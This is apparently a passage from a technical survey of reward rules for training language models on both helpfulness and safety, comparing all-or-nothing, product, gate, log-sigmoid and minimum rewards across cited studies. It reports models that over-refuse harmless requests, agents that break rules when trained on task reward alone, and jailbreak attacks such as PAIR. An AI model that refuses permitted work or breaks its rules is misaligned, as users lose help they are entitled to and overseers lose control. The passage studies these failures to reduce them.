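Zhang and colleagues' full method, WaltzRL, trains two agents. A conversation agent answers the user, and a feedback agent checks the answer and, if it finds a problem, writes advice for revising it. The training prompts were 10,000 adversarial attacks and 10,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. They also trained the conversation agent alone with the same reward, which is the better test of the reward itself. The table gives averages over three sets of attacks and two sets of harmless prompts.

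| System | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Single model, all-or-nothing reward | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Two agents, no training | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Two agents, only the feedback agent trained | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced both kinds of failure, whereas the filter reduced one and increased the other. But nearly all of the improvement in over-refusal came on OR-Bench, whose prompts came from the same source as the harmless training prompts. The over-refusal rate fell from 45.3% to 11.9% there, but only from 6.0% to 5.2% on FORTRESS, an unrelated benchmark. WildGuard judged the responses in both training and the final tests, and a vague answer passed as long as it was not a refusal.

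Zhang and colleagues did not train a model with a weighted sum, so their experiment doesn't show that the all-or-nothing rule is better than one. The two would probably have given similar results. A weighted sum that starts at 1 and subtracts a point for each failure differs from their reward only when a response is both harmful and an over-refusal, and such responses must be rare.

Adding the feedback agent mainly improved safety. Compared with the single trained model, WaltzRL cut successful attacks by more than two thirds and over-refusal by one percentage point. An attack now has to get past two models. Training the conversation agent too mainly reduced over-refusal, which was 14.2% when only the feedback agent was trained. The feedback agent requires extra computation, although it flagged responses for revision on only 6.7% of ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, a general test of helpfulness.

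The feedback agent has its own reward, and this one mixes a sum with a condition:

0.65 × improvement × label + 0.25 × label + 0.1 × format.

The improvement term is the conversation agent's reward after the revision minus its reward before, which is −1, 0 or 1. The label term is 1 if the feedback agent correctly classified the original answer, and the format term is 1 if a program could read the feedback agent's output. Zhang and colleagues froze the conversation agent and tried three versions of the reward. When they rewarded improvement whether or not the label was right, the labels became less accurate during training. Rewarding improvement only when the label was correct kept accuracy higher. Adding the separate label term gave the most accurate labels but slightly less useful advice. They therefore used the full formula in the first stage of training and dropped the separate label term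 in the second.

As a side effect, the condition removes penalties as well as rewards, because improvement can be negative. Suppose the original answer was fine, but the feedback agent flags it and the revision makes it worse. Improvement is −1 and label is 0, so their product is 0. In the second stage, the feedback agent therefore gets the same reward for spoiling a good answer as for correctly leaving it alone.

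### Long lists of instructions

The most direct comparison between an all-or-nothing reward and partial credit comes from work on following instructions. In November 2025, He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, also at Meta, described a benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote a rubric for each one, with an average of six to ten criteria depending on the category. They also trained Llama 4 Maverick with three rewards:

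- all-or-nothing, which is 1 only if the response meets every criterion;
- fractional, which is the share of criteria that the response meets;
- hybrid, which is the average of the other two.

During training, one fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick wrote the rubrics and another checked responses against them. The checker agreed with human experts about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini did, and o3-mini judged the final test. Each score below is the percentage of conversations in which the response met every criterion.

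| Reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, but the table probably contains errors. The three hybrid scores average 52.8, but the table gives 55.7. The fractional reward also appears to have made the model much worse at single requests and far better at remembering earlier instructions, which neither of the other rewards did. Swapping those two scores would make the row resemble the others without changing its average. The all-or-nothing reward's overall lead of 4.5 points over the fractional reward is more credible than any comparison by category, though He, Li and colleagues report no repeated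 runs.

They suggest two explanations. The first is that the all-or-nothing reward makes the model attend to every criterion, as the benchmark requires. This match between reward and benchmark is also the main objection to the result. The benchmark counts only full compliance, so one of the three rewards was the test metric itself. A test that counted the share of criteria met might have favoured the fractional reward. The objection matters less if users need every instruction followed.

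Their second explanation is that the fractional reward may be noisier because the checker makes mistakes on individual criteria. This is less convincing, since the all-or-nothing reward uses the same verdicts, and one wrong verdict can change it from 1 to 0.

Developers still use both all-or-nothing and fractional rewards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, gives a positive reward only for meeting every item, while *MDP-GRPO* (2026) uses the fraction of constraints met as the reward. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) criticizes all-or-nothing rewards as sparse and fractional rewards as ambiguous.

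### When partial credit helps and when it traps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found that whether partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward works better can depend on the starting policy. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the all-or-nothing reward gave 1 only for meeting both. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially met the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work.

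Suppose, for example, that 60% of responses meet only the easier constraint, 1% meet both and 39% meet neither. If partial success earns 0.5 and full success earns 1, the average reward is 0.31, so a partial success scores 0.19 above average and a full success scores 0.69 above it. In the simplified model that Shang and colleagues analyse, the upward push on an output is its probability times this difference. Treating each kind of response as one output, the push is 0.114 for partial success and 0.007 for full success. Partial successes grow so fast that the share of full successes initially falls. With the all-or-nothing reward, partial successes score slightly below average and the share of full successes rises from the start.

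With equal weights, the trap arises only if some responses meet neither constraint, because these lower the average reward enough for half credit to exceed it. Unequal weights could create the trap even if every answer to a borderline request were at least helpful or safe. Suppose that 60% of answers are refusals, 39% are helpful but harmful and 1% are both helpful and safe, and that safety has a weight of 0.8. By the same calculation, the policy would first move towards refusals, and the share of answers that are both helpful and safe would fall.

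Shang and colleagues also found the opposite case, in which the model quickly learned both constraints with partial credit but failed to learn with the all-or-nothing reward. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) reports another result in favour of partial credit, using a reward that gave programs some credit for valid syntax, for running and for producing output. The model trained with this reward was the only one evaluated that passed any of the tests for a problem, but it did so on just one of 20 prompts. It had also trained for longer, because it continued from an earlier reinforcement learning run.

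Programming suits a comparison of the two rules because a program can pass all its tests or only some of them. *Beyond Binary* (2026) criticises all-or-nothing test rewards as severely sparse and proposes rewards based on partial success. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the rules more carefully in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models using GRPO and RLOO, a similar algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation. Training ran for 768 steps with 16 attempts per problem and no KL penalty, and they changed only the reward. The table gives the share of 403 test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

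| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all tests | One attempt: pass rate | 16 attempts: all tests | 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

On a single attempt, the two rewards lead to almost the same score for two of the three models, and the all-tests reward leads to a higher score for Qwen3-4B. With 16 attempts, the all-tests reward leads to higher scores for all three models, by about two points, or seven to nine problems. In the main experiment, with DeepSeek-R1-7B and GRPO, the pass-rate reward led to faster learning at first, but the advantage disappeared. Giving harder tests more weight did not help, and neither did switching from the pass-rate reward to the all-tests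 reward after 256 steps.

Li and colleagues then examined why the extra information helped so little. On 392 problems where none of the model's 16 programs passed every test, they measured whether an update based on pass rates made a known correct solution more likely. The update had almost no effect, because some failing programs pushed the model towards the solution and others pushed it away, largely cancelling out.

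The pass rate was a poor measure of how close a program was to being correct. On one problem, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, while a program with a better approach and one logical error passed none. Li and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the failures into programs that needed a small fix and programs with the wrong approach. On 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of failure, a program with the wrong approach passed more tests than any fixable program.

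Partial credit for helpfulness and safety has a similar weakness. The full instructions, the detailed guide and the refusal each meet only one of the two criteria under the thresholds from the phone example, so each gets half credit. But the guide needs only one passage removed, while the refusal contains almost nothing a good answer could use.

### What the rule discards

An all-or-nothing reward scores every failure the same, no matter how bad it is. Suppose one policy gives the safe overview 90% of the time and full instructions for defeating the lock 10% of the time, while another gives the overview 89% of the time and refuses otherwise. The all-or-nothing rule ranks the first policy higher, though most developers would surely release the second.

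The same problem affects long rubrics, where a trivial fault counts as much as a serious one. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) argues that factual correctness must count for more than style. One of its rewards weights essential criteria at 1.0 and optional ones at 0.3. With five essential criteria and one optional criterion, a response scores 0.94 if it misses only the optional one and 0.81 if it misses only an essential one. Under the all-or-nothing rule, both responses score 0. A developer who uses that rule should therefore leave optional criteria out of the rubric.

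A safety score of 0.79 earns nothing, while a score of 0.80 earns full reward. The thresholds therefore largely determine the balance between helpfulness and safety, as weights do in a sum. In the phone example, the detailed guide would earn as much as the overview if the developer lowered the safety threshold from 0.8 to 0.4, and the refusal would earn as much if the developer instead lowered the helpfulness threshold to 0.1. WaltzRL uses a similarly low helpfulness threshold, since it counts any response that isn't a refusal as helpful.

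Every overview that clears the thresholds receives a reward of 1, whether its helpfulness score is 0.6 or 0.95. If the starting policy writes nine barely adequate overviews for every excellent one, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps that ratio.

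## Products, gates and log-sigmoid sums

Unlike an all-or-nothing reward, several rules reward incremental improvement while still limiting how far success on one goal can make up for failure on the other. These include the product and the gate from the phone example, the sum of the logarithms of the two scores, and the minimum, which uses the lower of the two scores as the reward.

The rules differ in how much extra reward they give for a small improvement. The table covers three of the answers about the locked phone. Each cell shows the extra reward for raising helpfulness by 0.1, then the extra reward for raising safety by 0.1 instead. The hard refusal already has the top safety score.

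| Answer (helpfulness, safety) | Equal weights | Product | Sum of logs | Gate at 0.8 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide with risky passage (0.9, 0.4) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.04, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.22 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.10 |
| Safe overview (0.6, 0.9) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.15, 0.11 | 0.10, 0 | 0.10, 0 |
| Hard refusal (0.1, 1.0) | 0.05, – | 0.10, – | 0.69, – | 0.10, – | 0.10, – |

With a weighted sum, a given improvement in one score raises the reward by the same amount whatever the answer's current scores. The product, the sum of logs and the minimum all increase the reward more for an improvement in the weaker score than for the same improvement in the stronger one. The gate gives no extra reward for making the guide slightly safer, because a safety score of 0.5 is still below the threshold.

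### The product in OpenAI's safe-completions

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a safety-training method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its reward is

helpfulness × safety.

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is 1 if the response fully complies with OpenAI's written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline, minor one. Multiplying raw reward-model scores would not work because they can be negative. A response scoring −2 and −3 would get a reward of 6 and beat one scoring 2 and 2, which would get 4.

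The gain in reward from extra helpfulness is proportional to the answer's safety score. An extra 0.1 of helpfulness raises the reward by 0.1 for a fully safe answer, by 0.04 for the guide with the risky passage, and by nothing for an answer with a safety score of zero.

Safe-completion training scores the content of the answer. It replaced refusal training, which taught models to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of refusal training with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. One is worded like an engineering calculation, and the other is worded more directly as a how-to question. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second.

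This reward counts two forms of helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how fully a response does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's underlying goals and well-being, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and offering constructive alternatives. A response gets a high score if it does well on either.

The product would work badly without indirect helpfulness. A severe violation with a safety score of zero and a completely useless refusal would both earn zero, so training would not favor the refusal. In the phone example, the hard refusal earns 0.10 and the guide earns 0.36, although the guide would help a thief. If the refusal also told the user how to contact the manufacturer, and this raised its helpfulness to 0.5, it would earn 0.50, more than the guide. A developer could instead give safety more influence by raising the safety score to a power. Cubing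 it would cut the guide's reward to 0.06 and leave the refusal's at 0.10.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the post-training data the same. They then used an AI grader to score both models' responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones.

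Among safe responses, the model's helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. A hard refusal scores 1, safety information scores 2, and concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal score 3. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore mainly means that the model refused more constructively, which the training reward encouraged.

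Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy provided a more independent check. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest. The share of responses they rated clearly unsafe was a third lower for the safe-completion model.

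The remaining failures were also milder. An AI grader that did not see the policy rated the severity of each unsafe response, and the safe-completion model had fewer moderate or severe failures. Released models showed the same pattern. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in many other ways.

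In the controlled test, safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores could cause this pattern, since a useful answer with a small violation can receive a higher reward than a bare refusal.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the two scores, because the supervised training before reinforcement learning also changed. Refusal training had taught the model to comply or refuse, whereas the new version taught it to choose between a full answer, a safe high-level answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI had also rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that would not materially lower the barrier to harm. A weighted sum of the same scores might have done as well after the same supervised training,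 but Yuan and colleagues don't report testing one.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still multiplies the scores. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still has a section called "Safe Completions" but gives no reward formula. Its main safety metric is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policy does not disallow. A bare refusal would count toward that share, but separate tests measure over-refusal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 in both the safety metric and the over-refusal tests.

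Refusals also remain a training target in some areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model describes training it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. On tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Adding log-probabilities

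A year before safe-completions, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a conjunctive reward from probability theory. They call a response good on some goal if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference could be a reply like "I can't answer that". The formula that turns reward-model scores into preferences then gives

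P(good) = σ(score − reference score).

They want training to multiply each response's starting probability by P(good) to the power 1/β, and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 1, this gives the starting policy's responses in the proportions that would remain if someone discarded every response not judged good. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability by exp(reward ÷ β). The two match if

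reward = ln P(good) = ln σ(score − reference score).

With two goals, P(good) becomes the probability that a response is good on both. If the two judgements are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, this is the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

reward = ln σ(helpfulness score − its reference) + ln σ(safety score − its reference).

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare two responses. The first has a 90% chance of being good on each goal, while the second has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Summing the raw scores amounts to multiplying the odds, so the responses tie at 81 (9 × 9 for the first and 0.82 × 99 for the second). The log-sigmoid sum instead amounts to multiplying the probabilities, which gives the first response a 0.81 chance of being good on both goals and the second a 0.45 chance. With β at 1, this sum multiplies the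 first response's likelihood relative to the second by 1.8. With β at 0.1, the factor would be about 400.

This reward is the logarithm of a product, but it trains a different policy from the product itself. Suppose the four phone answers start equally likely, β is 0.1 and the scores are probabilities. The product leaves 14% of the probability on the guide and 0.4% on the full instructions. The sum of logs leaves about 2% on the guide and nothing on the full instructions, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

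In practice a developer has to set a floor on the scores, and very low scores can then dominate the update. If we raise the full instructions' safety score to 0.01, GRPO turns the log rewards into advantages of −1.59 for the full instructions, +0.72 for the guide, +0.98 for the overview and −0.11 for the refusal. The guide's advantage is about three-quarters of the overview's. Under the product it is well under half, because less of the product's range separates the worst answer from the others.

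### Less reason to chase high scores

The log-sigmoid transformation also weakens the incentive to over-optimise a reward model. A small rise in the raw score increases the transformed reward by (1 − P(good)) times that rise. This is almost the full rise for a poor response, half for one whose score equals the reference, and a hundredth for one with a 99% chance of being good.

For example, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues consider two responses whose chances of being good are 99% and 99.9%. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the raw score mostly rewards noise here.

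They tested this by training a very small version of Google's PaLM 2 on the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues had collected. They first trained for one goal at a time. With raw rewards, the helpfulness policy increasingly answered in lists, and the harmlessness policy, like Bai and colleagues' early policies, kept telling users to consult a therapist or another professional. The transformed reward reduced both tendencies and produced fewer responses with very high or very low scores.

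They then trained for both goals and compared the log-sigmoid sum with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The log-sigmoid sum did better throughout the range of KL penalties. The weighted sum got worse when the policy moved far from its starting point, a typical sign of over-optimisation.

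The log-sigmoid sum also did better when the policy had barely changed, and when the system picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples without any training. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues attribute these gains to the conjunction, since over-optimisation should matter little in these cases. This is plausible, but the test counted only joint success, which the log-sigmoid sum is designed to reward. The training prompts also came only from the helpfulness data, so the policy was trained on few hostile requests.

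Choosing the references serves much the same purpose as choosing the weights in a sum. Lowering the helpfulness reference makes responses count as helpful enough sooner, which shifts training towards safety. For reinforcement learning, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set this reference at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses, after finding that the best weighted sum slightly favoured helpfulness. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid function without a reference for each prompt did worse than the raw reward, and subtracting a reference without applying the log-sigmoid function made no difference.

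### How much depends on independence

The derivation assumes that, for a given response, whether people judge it helpful has no bearing on whether they judge it safe. This may not hold, because some raters are more lenient than others about everything. Raters may also imagine different users. Someone who pictures a forgetful owner of the locked phone may find the guide both useful and harmless, while someone who pictures a thief may object to it on both counts.

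Without the assumption, the separate probabilities only set limits:

P(helpful) + P(safe) − 1 ≤ P(both) ≤ the smaller of P(helpful) and P(safe).

In the worked example, the first response has a 90% chance of being good on each goal, so its chance of being good on both is between 80% and 90%. The second response's chance of being good on both is only between 44% and 45%, so the first is more likely to meet both goals however the two judgements are related.

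The log-sigmoid sum's independence assumption matters more for borderline responses. A response with a 50% chance of meeting each goal could have anywhere from a 0 to 50% chance of meeting both, and independence puts it at 25%. A response with chances of 30% and 90% has between a 20% and 30% chance of meeting both, and independence puts it at 27%. The log-sigmoid sum therefore prefers the second response. But if the same raters tend to approve of both qualities, the first response's chance of meeting both goals could be as high as 50%, while the second's can't exceed 30%. A developer could avoid the assumption by asking raters or a judge directly whether each response meets both goals.

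### Gates in Llama 2 and Qwen3Guard

Liu and colleagues used a gate when they paid for brevity only in correct answers. Meta had already used one for safety. *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which Meta combined as follows:

- the safety score, if the prompt carried a tag marking it as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15;
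- the helpfulness score otherwise.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. Any unsafe response it missed on an untagged prompt would be scored on helpfulness alone.

In the phone example, the tag determines which answer ranks first. Without a tag, the guide ranks first with a reward of 0.9, followed by the overview at 0.6, the refusal at 0.1 and the full instructions at 0. With a tag, the refusal ranks first at 1.0, followed by the overview at 0.9, the guide at 0.4 and the full instructions at 0. The overview comes second in both cases because neither branch rewards helpfulness and safety in the same answer. *Llama 2 follow-up*, in the newsletter Interconnects, raised the related objection that it was unclear what to do when one score is high and the other low.

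The rule can give a response a higher reward for failing the safety check. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 and a safety score of 0.20 gets a reward of 0.05. If its safety score falls to 0.14, that score replaces the helpfulness score and the reward rises to 0.14.

The hybrid reward in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) avoids this problem by capping the reward for failures:

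- min(−10, helpfulness score), if the model's reasoning or its answer is unsafe;
- min(−5, helpfulness score), if the answer is a refusal;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, detects unsafe content and refusals, and a separate reward model scores helpfulness. The Qwen Team compared a reward that uses both models with a safety-only reward, which was 1 if the classifier passed both the reasoning and the answer, and 0 otherwise. They trained Qwen3-4B only on harmful prompts, with and without a reasoning stage before the answer, and tested it on 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts. The last column shows the win rate on Arena-Hard, a general test of response quality.

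| Mode | Training | Safe, by WildGuard | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Refusals | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| No reasoning | Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| No reasoning | Hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning | None | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | Safety only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
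| Reasoning | Hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

The safety-only reward produced near-perfect safety through mass refusal. According to WildGuard, the hybrid reward raised safety from about 60% to over 97% without making the model refuse more often than before training. The second judge also found a large improvement, but still rated 13–17% of the hybrid model's responses unsafe.

The judges agreed almost perfectly about the model that refused nearly everything, since a bare refusal leaves little to disagree about. The hybrid reward penalises refusals even when the request is harmful, so it pushes the model towards substantive replies to such requests, which may contain borderline material. It also lowered reasoning-mode accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 55.9% to 51.2%.

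Because of the middle level, training treats refusals differently as the policy becomes safer. If the classifier labels the guide unsafe, the phone answers receive rewards of −10, −10, 0.6 and −5, and GRPO gives them advantages of −0.89, −0.89, +1.53 and +0.25. While the policy still produces unsafe answers, training slightly encourages the refusal (+0.25), though far less than it would under a single very large safety penalty. Once all the sampled answers are safe, refusals score below the average and become less likely.

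*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) applies a simpler conditional penalty to agents that must follow rules while carrying out tasks. An attempt keeps its task reward if it follows the rules and has a penalty subtracted if it breaks them. After training with this reward, the agent completed the task within restricted permissions in 91.7% of attempts, compared with 72.9% before training and 25.0% after training on the task reward alone. The large drop shows how strongly training on the task reward alone can encourage rule-breaking. The penalty relied on programmatic checks of compliance, which are rarely available for harm in conversation.

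### Different rewards for different prompts

Llama 2's tags also point to another approach, which is to sort prompts before training and use a different reward for each kind. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, need only a label of harmful or benign for each prompt. On harmful prompts, the model earns a reward for refusing. On benign prompts, it pays a penalty of the same size for refusing, and an answer earns a bonus of

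max(normalised helpfulness, 0),

where the normalisation is the same as in GRPO. The model can also earn a small reward for the correct format, with its reasoning about safety before its answer. Cutting the bonus off at zero stops a mediocre answer to a benign prompt from scoring below a refusal.

Training took fewer than 200 steps. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies, from 67.7% to 4.6%. It also raised the model's accuracy on benign prompts that resemble harmful ones from 88.9% to 91.3%. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the attack's success rate fell from 44.4% to 0.2%, but accuracy on the benign prompts also fell, from 96.3% to 93.1%. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on school mathematics fell by 8.3 percentage points.

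*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) describes a similar method called TARS. A harmful prompt gets a safety reward of 1 if the highest harm score from OpenAI's moderation classifier is below 0.1, and otherwise 1 minus that score. A harmless prompt gets a helpfulness reward between 0 and 1. The only product in TARS multiplies the safety or helpfulness reward by a format score, which is 1 if the response has the correct reasoning format and 0 if it doesn't.

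TARS gives any safe response to a harmful request the full reward, whereas *AlphaAlign* specifically rewards refusals. But refusing is the easiest way to be safe. When Kim, Tajwar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off, responses became very short, and the model also started refusing harmless requests. Qwen3Guard's safety-only reward failed in the same way.

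Adding harmless prompts, including some that merely looked harmful, reduced the problem. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%, and larger shares made the model safer but also more likely to refuse. The share therefore works like a weight, because the average reward over all prompts is

share harmful × average safety on harmful prompts + share harmless × average helpfulness on harmless prompts.

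This is a weighted sum across prompts, and no single response has to satisfy both goals. In another run, they used one general preference model for both kinds of prompt. The results were close to the trade-off curve from separate rewards, though separate rewards gave a wider range of balances between the two goals. The mix of prompts may therefore matter as much as separating the rewards.

Both methods handle ambiguous requests poorly. If a developer labels the locked-phone request harmful, *AlphaAlign* rewards only a refusal, and TARS rewards the refusal at least as much as the overview. If the developer labels it harmless, neither method checks the answer for safety, so the full instructions could earn the highest reward.

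Other projects add some of the second goal back into each branch. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains agents that search the web. On safety-related prompts, it gives unsafe answers a negative score and safe answers a higher score if they are more helpful. It also rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones, since a harmless final answer can follow a risky search.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, combine a sum with gates. On harmful prompts, a safe response earns 1.5. On sensitive but harmless prompts, a response earns 0.5 for being safe and another 1.0 for complying. Their model can look up safety rules before it answers, and inventing a rule sets the whole reward to zero. Because the reward is a sum, one goal can still make up for the other. On a sensitive prompt, an unsafe answer that complied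 would earn 1.0, twice as much as a safe refusal.

This should seldom matter, because few answers to harmless prompts are unsafe. On Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised average safety from 96.0% to 98.9% and cut average over-refusal from 16.3% to 6.0%. Most of the drop in over-refusal came on OR-Bench, where the rate fell from 47.2% to 6.0%. OR-Bench's prompts come from the same collection as the sensitive training prompts. On XSTest, over-refusal fell from 13.6% to 7.6%. The training also included a correction for looking up rules too often, so the gains are not due to the reward alone.

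### Jumps at the threshold

A gate, like the all-or-nothing rule, makes the reward jump at the safety threshold. Safety beyond the threshold adds no reward, so the policy has an incentive to produce the most helpful answer that only just passes.

Suppose the policy can produce answers with any helpfulness and safety scores that add up to 1.5. A gate with a safety threshold of 0.8 gives the highest reward to an answer that scores 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety. The product is highest when both scores are 0.75, which puts safety below the gate's threshold. A gate therefore suits a developer who can say what level of safety is acceptable, while a product suits one who can't set that threshold but trusts the scores to reflect severity.

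A developer can also replace the jump with a steep slope:

helpfulness × σ(20 × (safety − 0.8)).

An answer then keeps 12% of its helpfulness reward at a safety score of 0.7, 50% at 0.8 and 88% at 0.9. Lowering the coefficient of 20 makes the slope gentler, so the rule rewards improvements further below the threshold but also gives unsafe answers more reward. TARS has a much smaller jump, because its safety reward rises only from 0.9 to 1 when the harm score drops below 0.1.

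### The minimum

Taking the lower of the two scores avoids jumps without letting a strong score make up for a weak one. Under this rule, the phone answers earn 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. The guide earns 0.4 whether its helpfulness is 0.4 or 0.9, whereas the product would more than double as helpfulness rose between those values. If the scores are probabilities, the minimum is the upper limit on the chance that a response is both helpful and safe. An equal-weight sum ranks answers by the lower limit, and the product lies between the two limits.

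*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) treats the minimum as the "AND" of several tasks. It proves that the best achievable value on the combined task is no higher than the best value on any single task. This bound is of little use to a developer balancing helpfulness and safety. In the earlier example with two extreme answers and a partial answer at (0.45, 0.45), a policy can score 1 on either goal alone, so the bound is 1, but the best average minimum is 0.45.

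The minimum also depends heavily on how the two scales compare. If one model's helpfulness scores rarely exceed 0.7 and the other's safety scores rarely fall below 0.8, the minimum is the helpfulness score for most answers. Differences in safety would then affect training only if an answer's safety score dropped below its helpfulness score.

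## Sparse rewards when joint success is rare

An all-or-nothing reward can make passing responses more common only if the policy already produces some, and each added criterion makes a pass less likely. If a response has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, its chance of meeting them all is 16.8% with five criteria (0.7⁵) and 2.8% with ten.

Under GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all score 0 or all score 1. With a joint success rate of p and G responses, the chance of such a silent group is

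(1 − p)ᴳ + pᴳ,

where the two terms cover all failing and all passing. The table assumes independent criteria, each met 70% of the time.

| Criteria | Joint success | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 6% | almost 0% |
| 2 | 49% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 23% | almost 0% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 80% | 16% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 99% | 95% |

At a success rate of 90%, 43% of groups of eight provide no learning signal, the same share as at 10%. Groups that all pass waste computation, but this is usually less harmful than when all fail, because the policy has little left to learn from those prompts. The policy can still fail occasionally on them, though, and rare failures matter for safety. At a success rate of 99%, 92% of groups contain no failure to learn from.

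*ExTra* (2026) proves that the KL penalty, if there is one, still applies to a group with no successes. The penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point, with no reward to oppose it. A single success changes this considerably. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with rewards of 0 or 1, the strength of a group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards. One success in eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, against a maximum of 0.5 for an even split, so the main difficulty is getting even one success.

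### How common silent groups are

Real criteria are rarely independent. If the same responses tended to meet all five criteria, joint success could be as high as 70%, and if the criteria conflicted, it could be zero. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B met 79% of the individual criteria in AdvancedIF and met every criterion in 44% of conversations. If each conversation had six to ten independent criteria, a 79% success rate on each criterion would produce joint success in 10–25% of conversations.

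Part of that gap probably comes from some conversations being much easier than others, and this variation doesn't help GRPO. Suppose joint success averages 45%. If every prompt has that rate, about 1% of groups of eight give no learning signal because all eight responses get the same reward. If half the prompts have a rate of 85% and the other half 5%, the average is the same, but 47% of groups give no signal.

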